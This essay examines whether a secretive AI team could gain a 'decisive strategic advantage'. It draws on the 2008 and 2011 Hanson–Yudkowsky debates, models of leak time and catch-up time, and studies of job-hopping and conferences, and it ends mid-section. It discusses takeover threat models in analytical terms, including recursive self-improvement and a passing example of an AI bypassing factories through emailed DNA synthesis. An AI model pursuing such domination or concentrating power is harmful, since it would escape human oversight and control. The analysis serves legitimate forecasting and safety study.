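# Could a secret team gain a decisive lead in advanced AI? Why information leaks matter

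## What a decisive lead would be, and how research results reach rivals

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that does most mental work better than people do, and each keeps some of its findings secret from the others. If one team found a method that made its AI far more capable, its advantage would depend on how long it was the only one with the method and what it could do in that time. With a powerful enough method and years before anyone else had it, a small group working in secret might end up imposing its terms on everyone else. If rivals had the method within a few months, the team would gain only some customers and prestige.

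Forecasters have long disagreed about which of these to expect. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question most directly, first in 2008 on a blog they then shared, and again in 2011. The book that collects their exchanges describes an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose costs fall so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance of doing this. Part of the answer must be that UberTool can keep its tools from rivals.

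### What makes a lead decisive

A decisive lead is an advantage large enough for its holder to overpower or dictate to all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this extreme outcome its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, a summary Katja Grace (2014) wrote for a reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

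A decisive lead is hard to achieve, and what it requires changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination also takes more than the power to destroy, because whoever has the lead may need to be safe from every present and future attack.

Ordinary leads fall well short of this. A scientific lead means knowing something first, and a commercial lead means earning money from it. A commercial lead can arise without secrecy. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even after telling everyone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* considers whether an early lead could compound instead of eroding. Such a lead would fall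 somewhere between an ordinary lead and a decisive one, because rivals who matched the leader's AI might still not match its economic results.

A highly capable AI does not guarantee anyone a decisive lead either. Grace imagines an AI whose copies together outperform all of humanity. If the company that made it has sold versions to thousands of organisations, the copies work for different owners and no owner is decisively ahead. She thinks new technologies usually turn out this way.

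The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated, in a guest passage of Grace's summary, that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Taken literally, that makes the team as productive as ten trillion dollars of ordinary spending, which Christiano called only a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. One reader objected that the team need not outproduce the whole economy, because it could target the armies alone, or steal. Christiano answered that stealing on that scale requires the team to be better at theft than everyone else is, and that governments would more likely confiscate the assets of a firm that had grown so dominant. This answer seems right for a firm whose strength is visible but weaker for a team that nobody suspects, and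 Christiano himself allowed that a rapid and unexpected jump in capability could change his conclusion.

One can also measure the advantage in years. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years a single nation could have taken over the entire world of 30 years earlier. His evidence is mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he expects that fighter planes would beat planes three decades older until they ran out of ammunition. He says that he is no historian, and the figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Still, it gives a sense of scale: at the pace of the industrial era, a lead of a year or two over the nearest rival is nowhere near decisive. (The required number of years would shrink if technology moved faster.)

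### Local progress and shared progress

Progress is local when one group makes most of it, building on its own results, and so pulls ahead of the rest. It is shared when many groups contribute and all soon benefit, so they advance together.

Hanson described the purest case of a local lead on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture and applies it to its system, which soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky expected something like this. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast means weeks or hours.

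Whether AI progress will be fast and whether it will be local are separate questions, though people often conflate them. Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects it to spread across the world, with no single system in front. Kokotajlo argues that a lead could become decisive even if the world as a whole moves through the transition gradually. The speed at which AI improves is therefore not enough by itself to determine whether the improvement will stay in one place. Answering that requires looking at how research results spread.

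### Three secrets and the ways they get out

A team with a new method has three things to hide: the fact that it can be done, the knowledge of how to do it, and the resulting system. For AI, the system is mainly the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model. Bostrom similarly treats openness about capabilities, science and source code as different policies with different effects.

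The fact that something works is the hardest research result to keep secret, because it fits into one sentence. An employee can reveal it at dinner without mentioning any technical details, and rivals then know that the effort is worth making. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. But participants named pressures that would spread the capabilities anyway, including insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. These are expectations, and the interviews did not measure how quickly results leak.

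Knowledge of how to do it travels more slowly. Some of it is in documents and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which spreads more easily through people than through documents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information but do not stop researchers from taking their expertise and general insights to their next employer.

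A model's weights don't leak in conversation; somebody has to copy them. But a single successful theft gives the thief everything the model can do, even if the thief has no idea how the team trained it. The thief does not gain the skill to build its successor. It is hard to see from outside how well companies guard their secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, and that other cases have likely stayed unknown. It also warns of companies that protect their products well but their trade secrets badly. Stolen research is different from stolen weights, so the two known cases mostly concern the knowledge of how to build models.

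Results reach rivals by several routes:

- People change jobs and take what they know along; Bostrom counts interns as well as staff.
- Researchers speak at conferences and publish papers, partly because the ablest of them prefer employers who let them build a reputation, so that a team which forbids publication pays for it in hiring.
- People who work in the same building or town meet and talk.
- Customers can study a product on sale, and rivals are among the customers.
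- Spies, hackers and disloyal employees steal.
- Other teams, working on the same problem from the same published papers, find the answer themselves.

A leak occurs when a group's results reach rivals in a way the group did not choose for its own sake. Publication that a company tolerates to keep its researchers is therefore at least partly a leak. Rivals can also rediscover results independently, which is not a leak and is the only route that security measures and contracts cannot block.

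A team can close the other routes up to a point, but at a cost. In a 2014 Overcoming Bias post reviewing Bostrom's book, Hanson observed that a project that isolates itself may prevent others from building on its gains, but also forgoes revenue that would help it grow. Innovators usually support themselves by selling access to what they have made.

### Leak time and catch-up time

Leak time runs from a group's discovery until rivals learn it. Catch-up time runs until rivals match the capability, whether through a leak, by copying or by finding a method themselves. The two can differ greatly. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

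A rival who has a working copy of the leader's software and the machines to run it has almost caught up, while one who has only heard how it works may have a year of engineering ahead. This fits the distinction between the three secrets. It also bears on a discussion among readers of Grace's summary about Bostrom's claim that a rival may need many months to switch to a better approach even if it can closely monitor the leader. One reader, Larks, asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not simply run it. Another, Daniel Filan, suggested that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was going to lose, and that the code might suit the leader's particular computers. A third pointed out that a rival could monitor a project closely without having its code.

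Catch-up time can also be shorter than leak time, because a rival may reach the same capability by another method while the leader's own method is still secret. A decisive lead therefore depends on catch-up time, and a long leak time helps the leader only to the extent that rivals lack good alternative methods.

### How many secrets make a lead

If a team makes *r* discoveries a year and each leaks after *L* years, then at any moment only that team has the discoveries it made in the last *L* years, or *r* × *L* in total. To illustrate with invented numbers, a team that makes 30 discoveries a year holds 30 exclusive discoveries if the leak time is one year, two or three if it is a month, and 90 if it is three years.

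A team with 30 secrets may only be level with its rival. If the rival also makes 30 discoveries a year and keeps each one secret for a year, it holds 30 secrets that the first team lacks.

Kokotajlo uses a similar toy model to reach a more worrying conclusion. Each project decides whether to publish an innovation or hoard it, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard is ahead of each of the others, even though the others together innovate faster. This answers the objection, raised by Hanson and others, that a project could pull ahead only by out-innovating the rest of the world combined. The gap between the leader and the runner-up also keeps growing in the model, because the leader adds to its hoard slightly faster.

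The growing gap depends on hoards that never leak, and Kokotajlo says himself that the simple model leaves out leaks, spies and sales. Put a leak time into it and the result changes. Say the leader makes 33 discoveries a year and the runner-up 30. With perfect secrecy the leader is 3 discoveries ahead after one year and 30 ahead after ten. If everything leaks after a year, the leader holds 33 secrets and the runner-up 30, and the gap stays at 3 however long the race goes on. (Kokotajlo adds that a project with more innovations should also innovate faster. That would widen the gap in either case.)

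Some discoveries improve an AI system much more than others, and counting them ignores this. If each of 30 secrets improves a system by 1%, and the improvements multiply, together they make it about 35% better. If one of them instead doubled performance, the system would be about 2.7 times as good as it was without them. So a team can be far ahead of a rival with the same number of secrets if it has made a discovery that large.

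Hanson's argument therefore depends heavily on what he calls lumpiness. He accepts that one team might jump far ahead if AI progress came in a few large lumps, but he reads the research on innovation as showing that most of the value usually lies in many small improvements. He proposed testing this with citations to scientific papers, which follow nearly the same distribution in most fields once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal, and Hanson expected that they would not be. He conceded that the test could fail if citations track only how a paper ranks within its field, because the distributions would then look alike even if the top discoveries were much bigger in one field than in another.

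Discoveries may also be worthless until they are combined. A reader of that post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until the complete set took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Bostrom models such cases with a small model he calls too simple to be realistic. An AI needs *k* key ideas, and a researcher finds each idea independently of the others at some rate *a* per year. A lone researcher finds any given idea within *y* years with probability 1 − e^(−*ay*), and all *k* ideas with probability (1 − e^(−*ay*))^*k*. For a group of *n* people who share everything, the rate is *na* instead of *a*.

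If each researcher would take a decade on average to find a given idea, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding it within a year, and a group of ten has about 63%. If the AI needs three ideas and each side must find all of them itself, the group's chance of success is about 25% and the lone researcher's is less than 0.1%, a ratio of nearly 300 to 1. If two of the three ideas are already public, the ratio drops to less than 7 to 1. Bostrom concludes that open research gives a small group a better chance of supplying the final idea.

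But in that world everyone else is also missing only one idea. If a hundred outside researchers are looking for it at the same rate, one of them will find it about five weeks after the small team does, on average.

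## The 2011 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated in person whether a small team could stay ahead of a much larger field, on 29 June 2011 at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their 2008 blog posts with a transcript of the debate. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly it leaves everyone else behind.

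The motion was that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or the first industrialists did of theirs. The term refers to the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing AI would design a still better machine, which would do the same again. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

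Yudkowsky had 45 votes to Hanson's 40 before the debate and 32 to Hanson's 33 after it, so Hanson won by losing fewer supporters. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) put the word "won" in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. The main effect was that twenty fewer people voted the second time, and Hanson told the audience that they should be undecided.

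Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than the debate's motion suggests. Both expected rapid growth and agreed that somebody should be working on the danger Yudkowsky described, but they differed over its probability. According to a summary by Kaj Sotala in the same book, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. Much of that difference came from disagreement about how many discoveries such an AI would require and whether one team could have them to itself.

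### Hanson's argument from leaks

Hanson started from his view that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements. Locomotives, for instance, became faster and more efficient in small steps. Even a good idea usually needs many supporting details worked out before it performs well. If AI is like this, a team that makes a real advance still has only one of the many pieces it needs.

Firms also choose to let some information leak. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that employees will leave and take its secrets with them. Hanson said it moves there anyway because it learns other companies' secrets in the same way. Companies make a similar trade-off when they send people to conferences. A company that stopped these leaks would therefore also lose the benefits it gets by allowing them.

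Companies try to keep some things secret, but Hanson thought they generally fail. He concluded that teams seldom get far ahead of others.

His example was the balance of secrets described earlier. If a team has thirty insights that others lack, and the others have thirty that the team lacks, its overall advantage may be small. If only one insight matters, it is much more likely that at some point one team has it and the rest do not.

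A simple calculation (not Hanson's) shows how much this matters. If sixty equally useful insights fall to two teams at random, one team ends up on average with about six more than the other, a tenth of the total. If a single insight is worth as much as all sixty, the team that finds it gets all of the value. Leaks will close the gap in either case, but in the first case the gap is already small.

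Hanson also thought that history supported his view. The first humans displaced their nearest competitors almost completely. When farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers accounted for only about 20–50% of the later population, by his figures, and the rest came from locals who copied them in time to survive. The pioneers of industry gained even less. He estimated that Western Europeans had increased their share of the world's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5. In 2008 he attributed this decline in the pioneers' advantage mainly to information leaking much more easily.

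This trend is suggestive, but it rests on three events, and counting descendants is an odd way to measure domination because a colonial power can rule people without replacing them. Hanson himself said during the debate that Edinburgh had not taken over the world by industrialising early, but that Northern Europe had come closer to doing so. In that case, information leaked among Europeans without protecting people elsewhere.

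### What widens the gap between the winner and the rest

In one of the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson asked more generally how much better the best product will be than the second best, or the average, when several firms compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed fifteen factors that could affect the answer, and three of them bear directly on secrecy.

"Info Leaks" narrow the gap between competitors, because the more they learn about one another's work, the more they copy the best of it. "Shared Standards" help them do so, because a firm can understand and use a rival's trick more easily if both build their products in the same way. "Lumpy Design" widens the gap, because a firm that gets a few crucial choices right can be far ahead of one that gets them wrong.

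Several of the other factors affect how a lead changes once a firm has it. The gap grows if earlier wins help a firm win again, or if the first firm to take a valuable resource can easily defend it. The gap shrinks if firms need parts from each other, since suppliers then gain from the winner's success. Antitrust authorities may also limit how much any firm can win. Having more competitors puts the best firm further above the average but closer to the second best. A decisive lead depends on the distance to the second best, so a crowded field should make one less likely.

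Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added that competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance and have fewer standards in common. He gave most weight to what he called "Recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He also thought that competitors share less when they see themselves as racing to be first to the Holy Grail than when their rewards rise smoothly. This is a problem for Hanson's use of evidence from ordinary industries. A company may tolerate many leaks if they threaten only some of its sales, but fewer if it expects the winner to take everything.

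### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that AI was missing about ten major insights, far fewer than sixty. He was certain the number was not one or a thousand, and thought it was probably not a hundred. He based this on what cognitive science did and did not yet understand, and called it more of an intuition than something he could quantify. With so few insights, the balance in Hanson's example could fail. Yudkowsky imagined a team that kept five insights to itself while people in industry published another ten, not quite realising that it mattered who had them, which would leave the team with fifteen insights and everyone else with ten.

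Hanson had objected to this view on a mailing list as early as 1998. He argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most of AI progress, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. No such page existed, so he concluded that the field must depend on many little insights that take years of reading and experience to acquire. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied by citing a new finding from evolutionary biology that challenged the idea that adaptation consists only of many tiny mutations.

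Hanson's single page of insights would be extremely valuable to a secret team, but also very easy to leak. Know-how that takes years to acquire is safer, but no single piece of it gives anyone a sudden advantage. A member of the 2011 audience similarly suggested that one key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of connected knowledge. Hanson answered with the example of the thirty insights, which explains why many small secrets tend to balance out but doesn't cover the case of a team that has built the whole database and kept it to itself.

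This dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence is. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which he said is better than other cities because of thousands of small advantages rather than its street plan. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. He noted that chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human brains, yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. He said that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson explained the gap with culture, which he said brings a species only small benefits until the species has enough of it, and then large ones. Humans could therefore have pulled ahead without any great improvement in the design of their brains. Both accounts fit the difference between humans and chimpanzees about equally well.

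Yudkowsky also listed advantages an AI would have over people, such as chips that run far faster than neurons and the ability to inspect and copy parts of itself. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* that every competing AI team has these advantages too, which seems right but incomplete. If everyone's machines think twenty times faster than people, the world economy speeds up but no team gets ahead of the others. Yudkowsky's argument requires one team to have a working prototype while the rest do not, for long enough to matter, so it again depends on secrecy.

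Yudkowsky said that teams can keep secrets if they are willing to spend a bit more money. When Hanson asked why firms don't do this, Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts and protects communications, does so successfully.

Hanson's question is a good one, because firms that could protect valuable knowledge cheaply ought to be doing so. If they are not, secrecy probably has drawbacks besides the expense. But as the example of the NSA suggests, an organisation that cares enough about secrecy and does not need customers may accept drawbacks that a software company would not. Hanson himself allowed for something similar, saying that in a total war it is wise to keep a technology within the alliance if it has strong military uses and few others.

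However, the NSA example fits awkwardly with the rest of what Yudkowsky said that evening. Asked about governments, he replied that when they try to develop AI, nothing happens, though he added that this might change with the state of the technology. He expected success to come from very bright researchers whom nobody pestered for progress reports. His example of successful secrecy was therefore a government agency, but he expected a small private team to build AI, and a decisive secret lead requires a single group that can both keep secrets and build AI.

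### Reading without being read

His other reply was that a secretive team could still learn from others. The Singularity Institute, where he worked and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would release theirs. The audience laughed, but the plan follows directly from the example of the five insights and the ten. A team that can read everyone else's results without sharing its own gets the benefits of Hanson's bargain and gives up nothing in return.

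Yudkowsky asked whether there was any industry in which firms share innovations with one another and can punish any firm that uses them without contributing. He couldn't think of one. Research seemed to him either published or proprietary, and he invited a room full of traders to tell him if three leading trading firms were swapping innovations while keeping them from outsiders. Hanson said that Silicon Valley comes close, since people there trade more with each other than with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called this a side effect rather than a deal, more like a lesser form of publication.

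He was right about published papers. Nobody can stop a secret team from reading them, and in 2011 universities did much of the world's AI research and published it. But a conversation reaches only the people present, and an engineer who never answers questions will probably hear less next time, even if nobody sets out to punish him.

A closed team can gain know-how by hiring experienced people, but those people can later leave for the same reasons they came. How much a team loses by being closed therefore depends on how much of the field's useful knowledge is in print and how much people pass on only in person. The debate did not settle this, and the answer may differ between fields or change over time.

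The plan also works only while few other teams adopt it. If every team keeps its results private and hopes that the rest will publish, there will soon be no new published research for any of them to use.

### One per cent of the progress

Yudkowsky made one of the best arguments against a secret lead in a 2008 post. He explained why the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools, could not have taken over the world that way. If a group makes 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, he wrote, then private tools that make the group 50% more productive raise its overall progress by only 0.5%.

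If a group produces a share *s* of the progress it uses and raises its own productivity by a fraction *g*, it speeds up by *s* × *g*. With *s* at 1%, it would have to become about a hundred times as productive to double its pace. Yudkowsky observed that universities and companies routinely burden their scientists with obstacles that waste more than 10% of their potential, so nobody would notice a speedup of half a per cent.

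The example becomes more damaging if secrecy reduces what a group receives from others. It assumes that Yudkowsky's group still receives everything from outside, which accounts for nearly all its progress. If others responded to its secrecy by sharing just 1% less, the group would lose 0.99% of its progress, about twice what it had gained from its secret tools.

A first improvement that leads to others does not help much either, unless the later ones are large. Yudkowsky considered a 50% boost that leads to a further 10% and then to 1%. The group would end up about 67% more productive, which is little use against a world with a thousand times as many brains. He compared this to a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) that improves its own code. It might make itself 50% faster, but only once, because running faster does not make it better at finding improvements.

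In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursion, Magic*, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that a worker with a computer is of course far more productive at some tasks, but that he was concerned with improvement that people can reinvest in better tools for making still better tools.

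The result would change if an AI could do the research itself. If it took over the intellectual work that the outside world now does for the group, *s* would rise. At 90%, the same 50% improvement would speed up the group's progress by 45%, and the next improvement would build on that. The two men could therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about AI. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that really worked to improve itself mainly by its own efforts. Hanson expected even very capable AIs to depend on innovations from all over the economy, as companies do now. But in *Debating Yudkowsky* he accepts the logic of the alternative. He describes a team whose AI finds new insights more efficiently than the combined efforts of all other teams that share their results, and objects only that an insight big enough to start this is quite unlikely.

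### Six conditions for a decisive secret lead

One can turn the debate into a list of what would have to be true for a secret team to gain a decisive lead. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky wrote such a list. It combines what Yudkowsky's scenario needs and what Hanson doubted with the arguments above.

1. A few large insights matter most. Otherwise the rivals' many small discoveries will roughly balance the team's own.
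2. The team can use its advantage before the advantage leaks.
3. The team can stop the outflow of its results without losing the inflow of everyone else's.
4. Rivals cannot use what leaks, because their systems are too different or because they lack the skill or equipment.
5. Each result speeds up the next, so that the lead grows faster than leaks can shrink it.
6. Rivals do not notice in time to respond.

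Even a team with an advantage would need time to use it. An audience member pointed out that a machine would have to wait for mines and factories however fast it could think. Yudkowsky replied that it might not need the existing ones, since laboratories already turned emailed DNA sequences into proteins within 72 hours. He was less confident about commercial advantages. He mentioned an analysis by Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 exchange, suggesting that whoever could run software copies of human brains 10% faster than anyone else would soon control the market for them. When Hanson objected that being 10% better at one thing is rarely a big advantage, Yudkowsky conceded that this was true in real life because markets are inefficient. He had just cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst took ten years to go out of business.

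In 2008, AI projects had little in common, so it was unclear whether rivals could use a leak. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, and would then think in different languages. It would often be easier for an AI to work something out again than to import it. Hanson answered that most technologies, like cars, start out in many styles and then settle on a standard one, and that those who keep unusual designs then fall behind. If so, a team with an unusual design is best protected against leaks early on, and as a standard emerges it must choose between keeping that protection and benefiting from everyone else's work.

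Hanson also had a reason to expect that rivals would notice. In his favoured scenario, a project succeeds in copying a human brain into software. Once news of this got out, it would attract enormous investment, even if the copy was very expensive to run. He could not imagine many ways of making such a copy, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He also expected the leader to start selling copies, at the risk of further leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. A team that wanted a decisive lead would have to turn down that money or use its system in some other way that nobody could see.

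A team may not need to meet all six conditions. If rivals can't use what leaks, preventing leaks matters much less. A big enough first insight could make later ones unnecessary, and Hanson allowed that an AI might reach overwhelming ability in one step. But the team must always be able to use its advantage in time, and that seems hard to do without rivals noticing unless it happens very quickly. The conditions can also conflict, since an insight big enough to be decisive may fit on Hanson's single page, and keeping it secret would then be the hardest part.

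### How the predictions have held up

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many incidental predictions, which readers have since tried to score. A detailed scoring in 2023 put Hanson slightly ahead overall, though other readers disputed several of its judgements.

Yudkowsky better predicted which approaches would work. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form that a computer can reason with, but language models have since far surpassed it. Hanson also thought it slightly more likely that software copies of human brains would arrive before hand-coded AI, but such copies look about as distant as they did in 2008.

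Hanson's view of computing power has held up better than Yudkowsky's. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes much of what followed. The computing power used to train the largest models doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky acknowledged how much computing power recent results had taken, but he attributed this to the researchers' limitations rather than to any basic fact of computer science. A project that needs thousands of expensive chips is harder to hide than a small project in a basement.

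The number of insights is still in dispute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company's GPT-4 model improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, which seems to fit Hanson's view. Some readers replied that the first system to reach a new level is often full of clumsy fixes that later prove unnecessary, and that the real difference may be one or two simple ideas and a lot more computing. Yudkowsky told Ngo that reality had landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 could do so many different things with such a simple design.

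Both men restated their positions in 2013. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more an AI can improve itself by using the abilities it has gained. Hanson wrote that an AI's power to redesign its own mind would be new, but that dozens of new factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times.

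They disagreed again in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without studying a single human game. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the knowledge people have accumulated is no great obstacle to a fast-learning AI. Hanson thought that it was very weak evidence, since he had always expected quick progress in narrow tools. The language models that came later learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better. (By August 2023 he was giving interviews under headlines such as "AIs will be our kids, not our killers", a title in *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*.)

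The prediction about standards matters most for secrecy. AI did converge on neural networks, and largely on one design, the Transformer. An improvement that one team makes to Transformers is now likely to work in other teams' models, and often for speech and images as well as text. The 2023 scoring counted this as a clear win for Hanson. Some readers objected that companies still train most new models from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. They have a point about machines exchanging what they know, but a rival that trains from scratch can still use a leaked method.

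However, Google researchers published the Transformer themselves in 2017, so its rapid spread is evidence of how quickly rivals can use a good method once they have it, but not of how long Google could have kept it secret.

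## Firms in Silicon Valley and other industries: how fast secrets spread

The economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) conducted the first systematic study of how fast different kinds of technical information reach rival firms, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals generally knew of a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

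The workings of a product leak sooner than the decision to develop it, probably because the two delays are measured from different dates. A firm decides to develop a product long before it has one, so a rival might hear of the project 18 months after it began and learn how the product works a year after it is finished.

These leak times support Hanson's view that firms generally fail to keep secrets. A year is also much shorter than the thirty years in Kokotajlo's examples of decisive leads.

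But an average can hide the secrets that matter most. If nine secrets in ten leak after four months and the tenth lasts seven years, the average is still one year, and a team may need only one long-lived secret if that secret is important enough. A survey of firms also depends on what they know about their rivals. A firm may never learn that a rival understood its process but decided not to use it, or it may wrongly assume that outsiders have worked something out. Mansfield also measured leak time, which is how long rivals took to get the information. They may have needed much longer to match the product.

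Citations give a rough idea of how much longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to scientific papers to track how research spreads through the American economy. It finds that a firm typically takes 3.3 years to cite another firm's science. For technology, the same method and companies give a lag of 4.8 years. Both lags are far longer than Mansfield's year, partly because a citation appears only after the rival has done its own work and written it up. The cited papers were already public, so much of this delay had nothing to do with secrecy.

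Science from the same field also spreads twice as fast in some industries as in others, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that promotes regional innovation. Slow publication accounts for part of the difference, so lags are probably shorter in a field like AI, where researchers often put papers online as soon as they finish them.

### Hiring

Silicon Valley's main competitor in the 1960s and 1970s was Route 128, a belt of technology companies around Boston. Route 128 fell behind in the 1980s, and the political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian thought a key difference was that people changed companies more often in Silicon Valley. *Noncompete-clause tyranny*, an article in Providence Business News, quotes her as writing that Silicon Valley firms at first sued departing employees, but the cases were slow or inconclusive, and most firms came to accept high turnover "as a cost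 of business in the ...". Data General, a leading Route 128 company, kept suing competitors and former employees.

Saxenian attributed this difference to culture, while the law professor Ronald Gilson attributed it to the law in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). Massachusetts allowed employers to enforce non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for some time after they leave, but California generally did not. Culture alone is not a very satisfying explanation, because firms everywhere prefer not to lose valued employees to competitors. The San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, points out that Silicon Valley firms also try to prevent such losses.

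Hanson said that companies move to Silicon Valley because the secrets they learn there make up for the ones they lose. If Gilson is right, that account needs a small correction, because any one company would do better still if it could hire other companies' engineers and keep its own, which Californian law makes difficult. According to Stanford Law School's account of Gilson's argument, California doesn't seem to have chosen this rule to encourage innovation. So companies accept the leaks as a condition of being there, and a team that found another way to keep its staff could have the benefits while avoiding most of the leaks.

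Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, tested whether people in Silicon Valley change jobs more often, because the evidence until then was mostly observers' reports. They found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. The rate in California's other computer clusters was similar to Silicon Valley's, which fits Gilson's explanation because the whole state has the same law. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the only cause.

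Postrel's *In Silicon Valley, Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation* reports Rebitzer's explanation that frequent job moves make sense only where the technology is so uncertain that it is worth running many experiments, including many that will fail. When one company's experiment succeeds, people can quickly move there. In most other industries, it is easier to design special-purpose parts that fit together. AI research looks much more like the first kind of industry. However, the study counted job changes and could not measure what people took with them, so it shows that hiring could carry a lot of knowledge between rivals, but not how much it did.

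### Conferences

Hanson's other example of a leak that firms tolerate was sending people to conferences. In *Like Stars*, Baruffaldi and Poege (2024) examined 6,846 computer science conferences held between 1996 and 2010, where about 4,800 firms presented papers or sponsored the event. They asked whether a firm was more likely to use a paper if it was presented at a conference the firm took part in. They counted a paper as used if the firm cited it in a patent within five years.

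Firms go to conferences on subjects they already care about, so they would probably cite papers from those conferences more often anyway. To allow for this, the study compared papers from the conferences a firm attended with papers from similar conferences it missed that year. On average across the sample, a firm had about a 0.17% chance of citing any particular paper. Attending the conference where the paper was presented raised that chance by about 0.12 percentage points.

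They then tried to rule out the possibility that scientists choose conferences that interested firms will attend. Scientists are more likely to attend a conference if they can fly there directly, and airlines don't plan routes around which firms might cite which papers. When Baruffaldi and Poege used only differences in attendance due to direct flights, the effect rose to about 0.3 points. This estimate may be higher because it mainly reflects scientists who are sensitive to travel costs, whom firms might otherwise struggle to meet.

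The benefit went almost entirely to firms that contributed a lot. Firms that presented a single paper, or only sponsored the conference, had no gain distinguishable from chance. This held even among the fifty firms with the most scientists, so small firms' lack of skill at learning can't be the whole explanation. Firms with two to four papers gained about 0.9 points, and those with five or more gained about 2. Firms that both presented work and sponsored the conference gained about 3. In interviews at two later conferences, company representatives said they wanted to give something back for what they had learned from the research community.

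This is discouraging for Yudkowsky's plan to read everyone else's results while publishing none of the important ones, but it is not conclusive. Baruffaldi and Poege could not observe firms whose people attended without presenting, and they measured the use of published research, mostly by university scientists, rather than the spread of secrets. Still, taking part in a conference also made firms more likely to cite the presenters' earlier papers, which they could have read without attending. This suggests that people miss much of what is in print until they talk to someone who wrote it.

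### Meetings in the same town

Saxenian also thought that Silicon Valley owed much of its success to conversation. The writer Tom Wolfe described bars such as the Wagon Wheel, where young people from the semiconductor industry went after work to gossip, brag and compare technical troubles. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone location data in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* to test whether such meetings spread knowledge.

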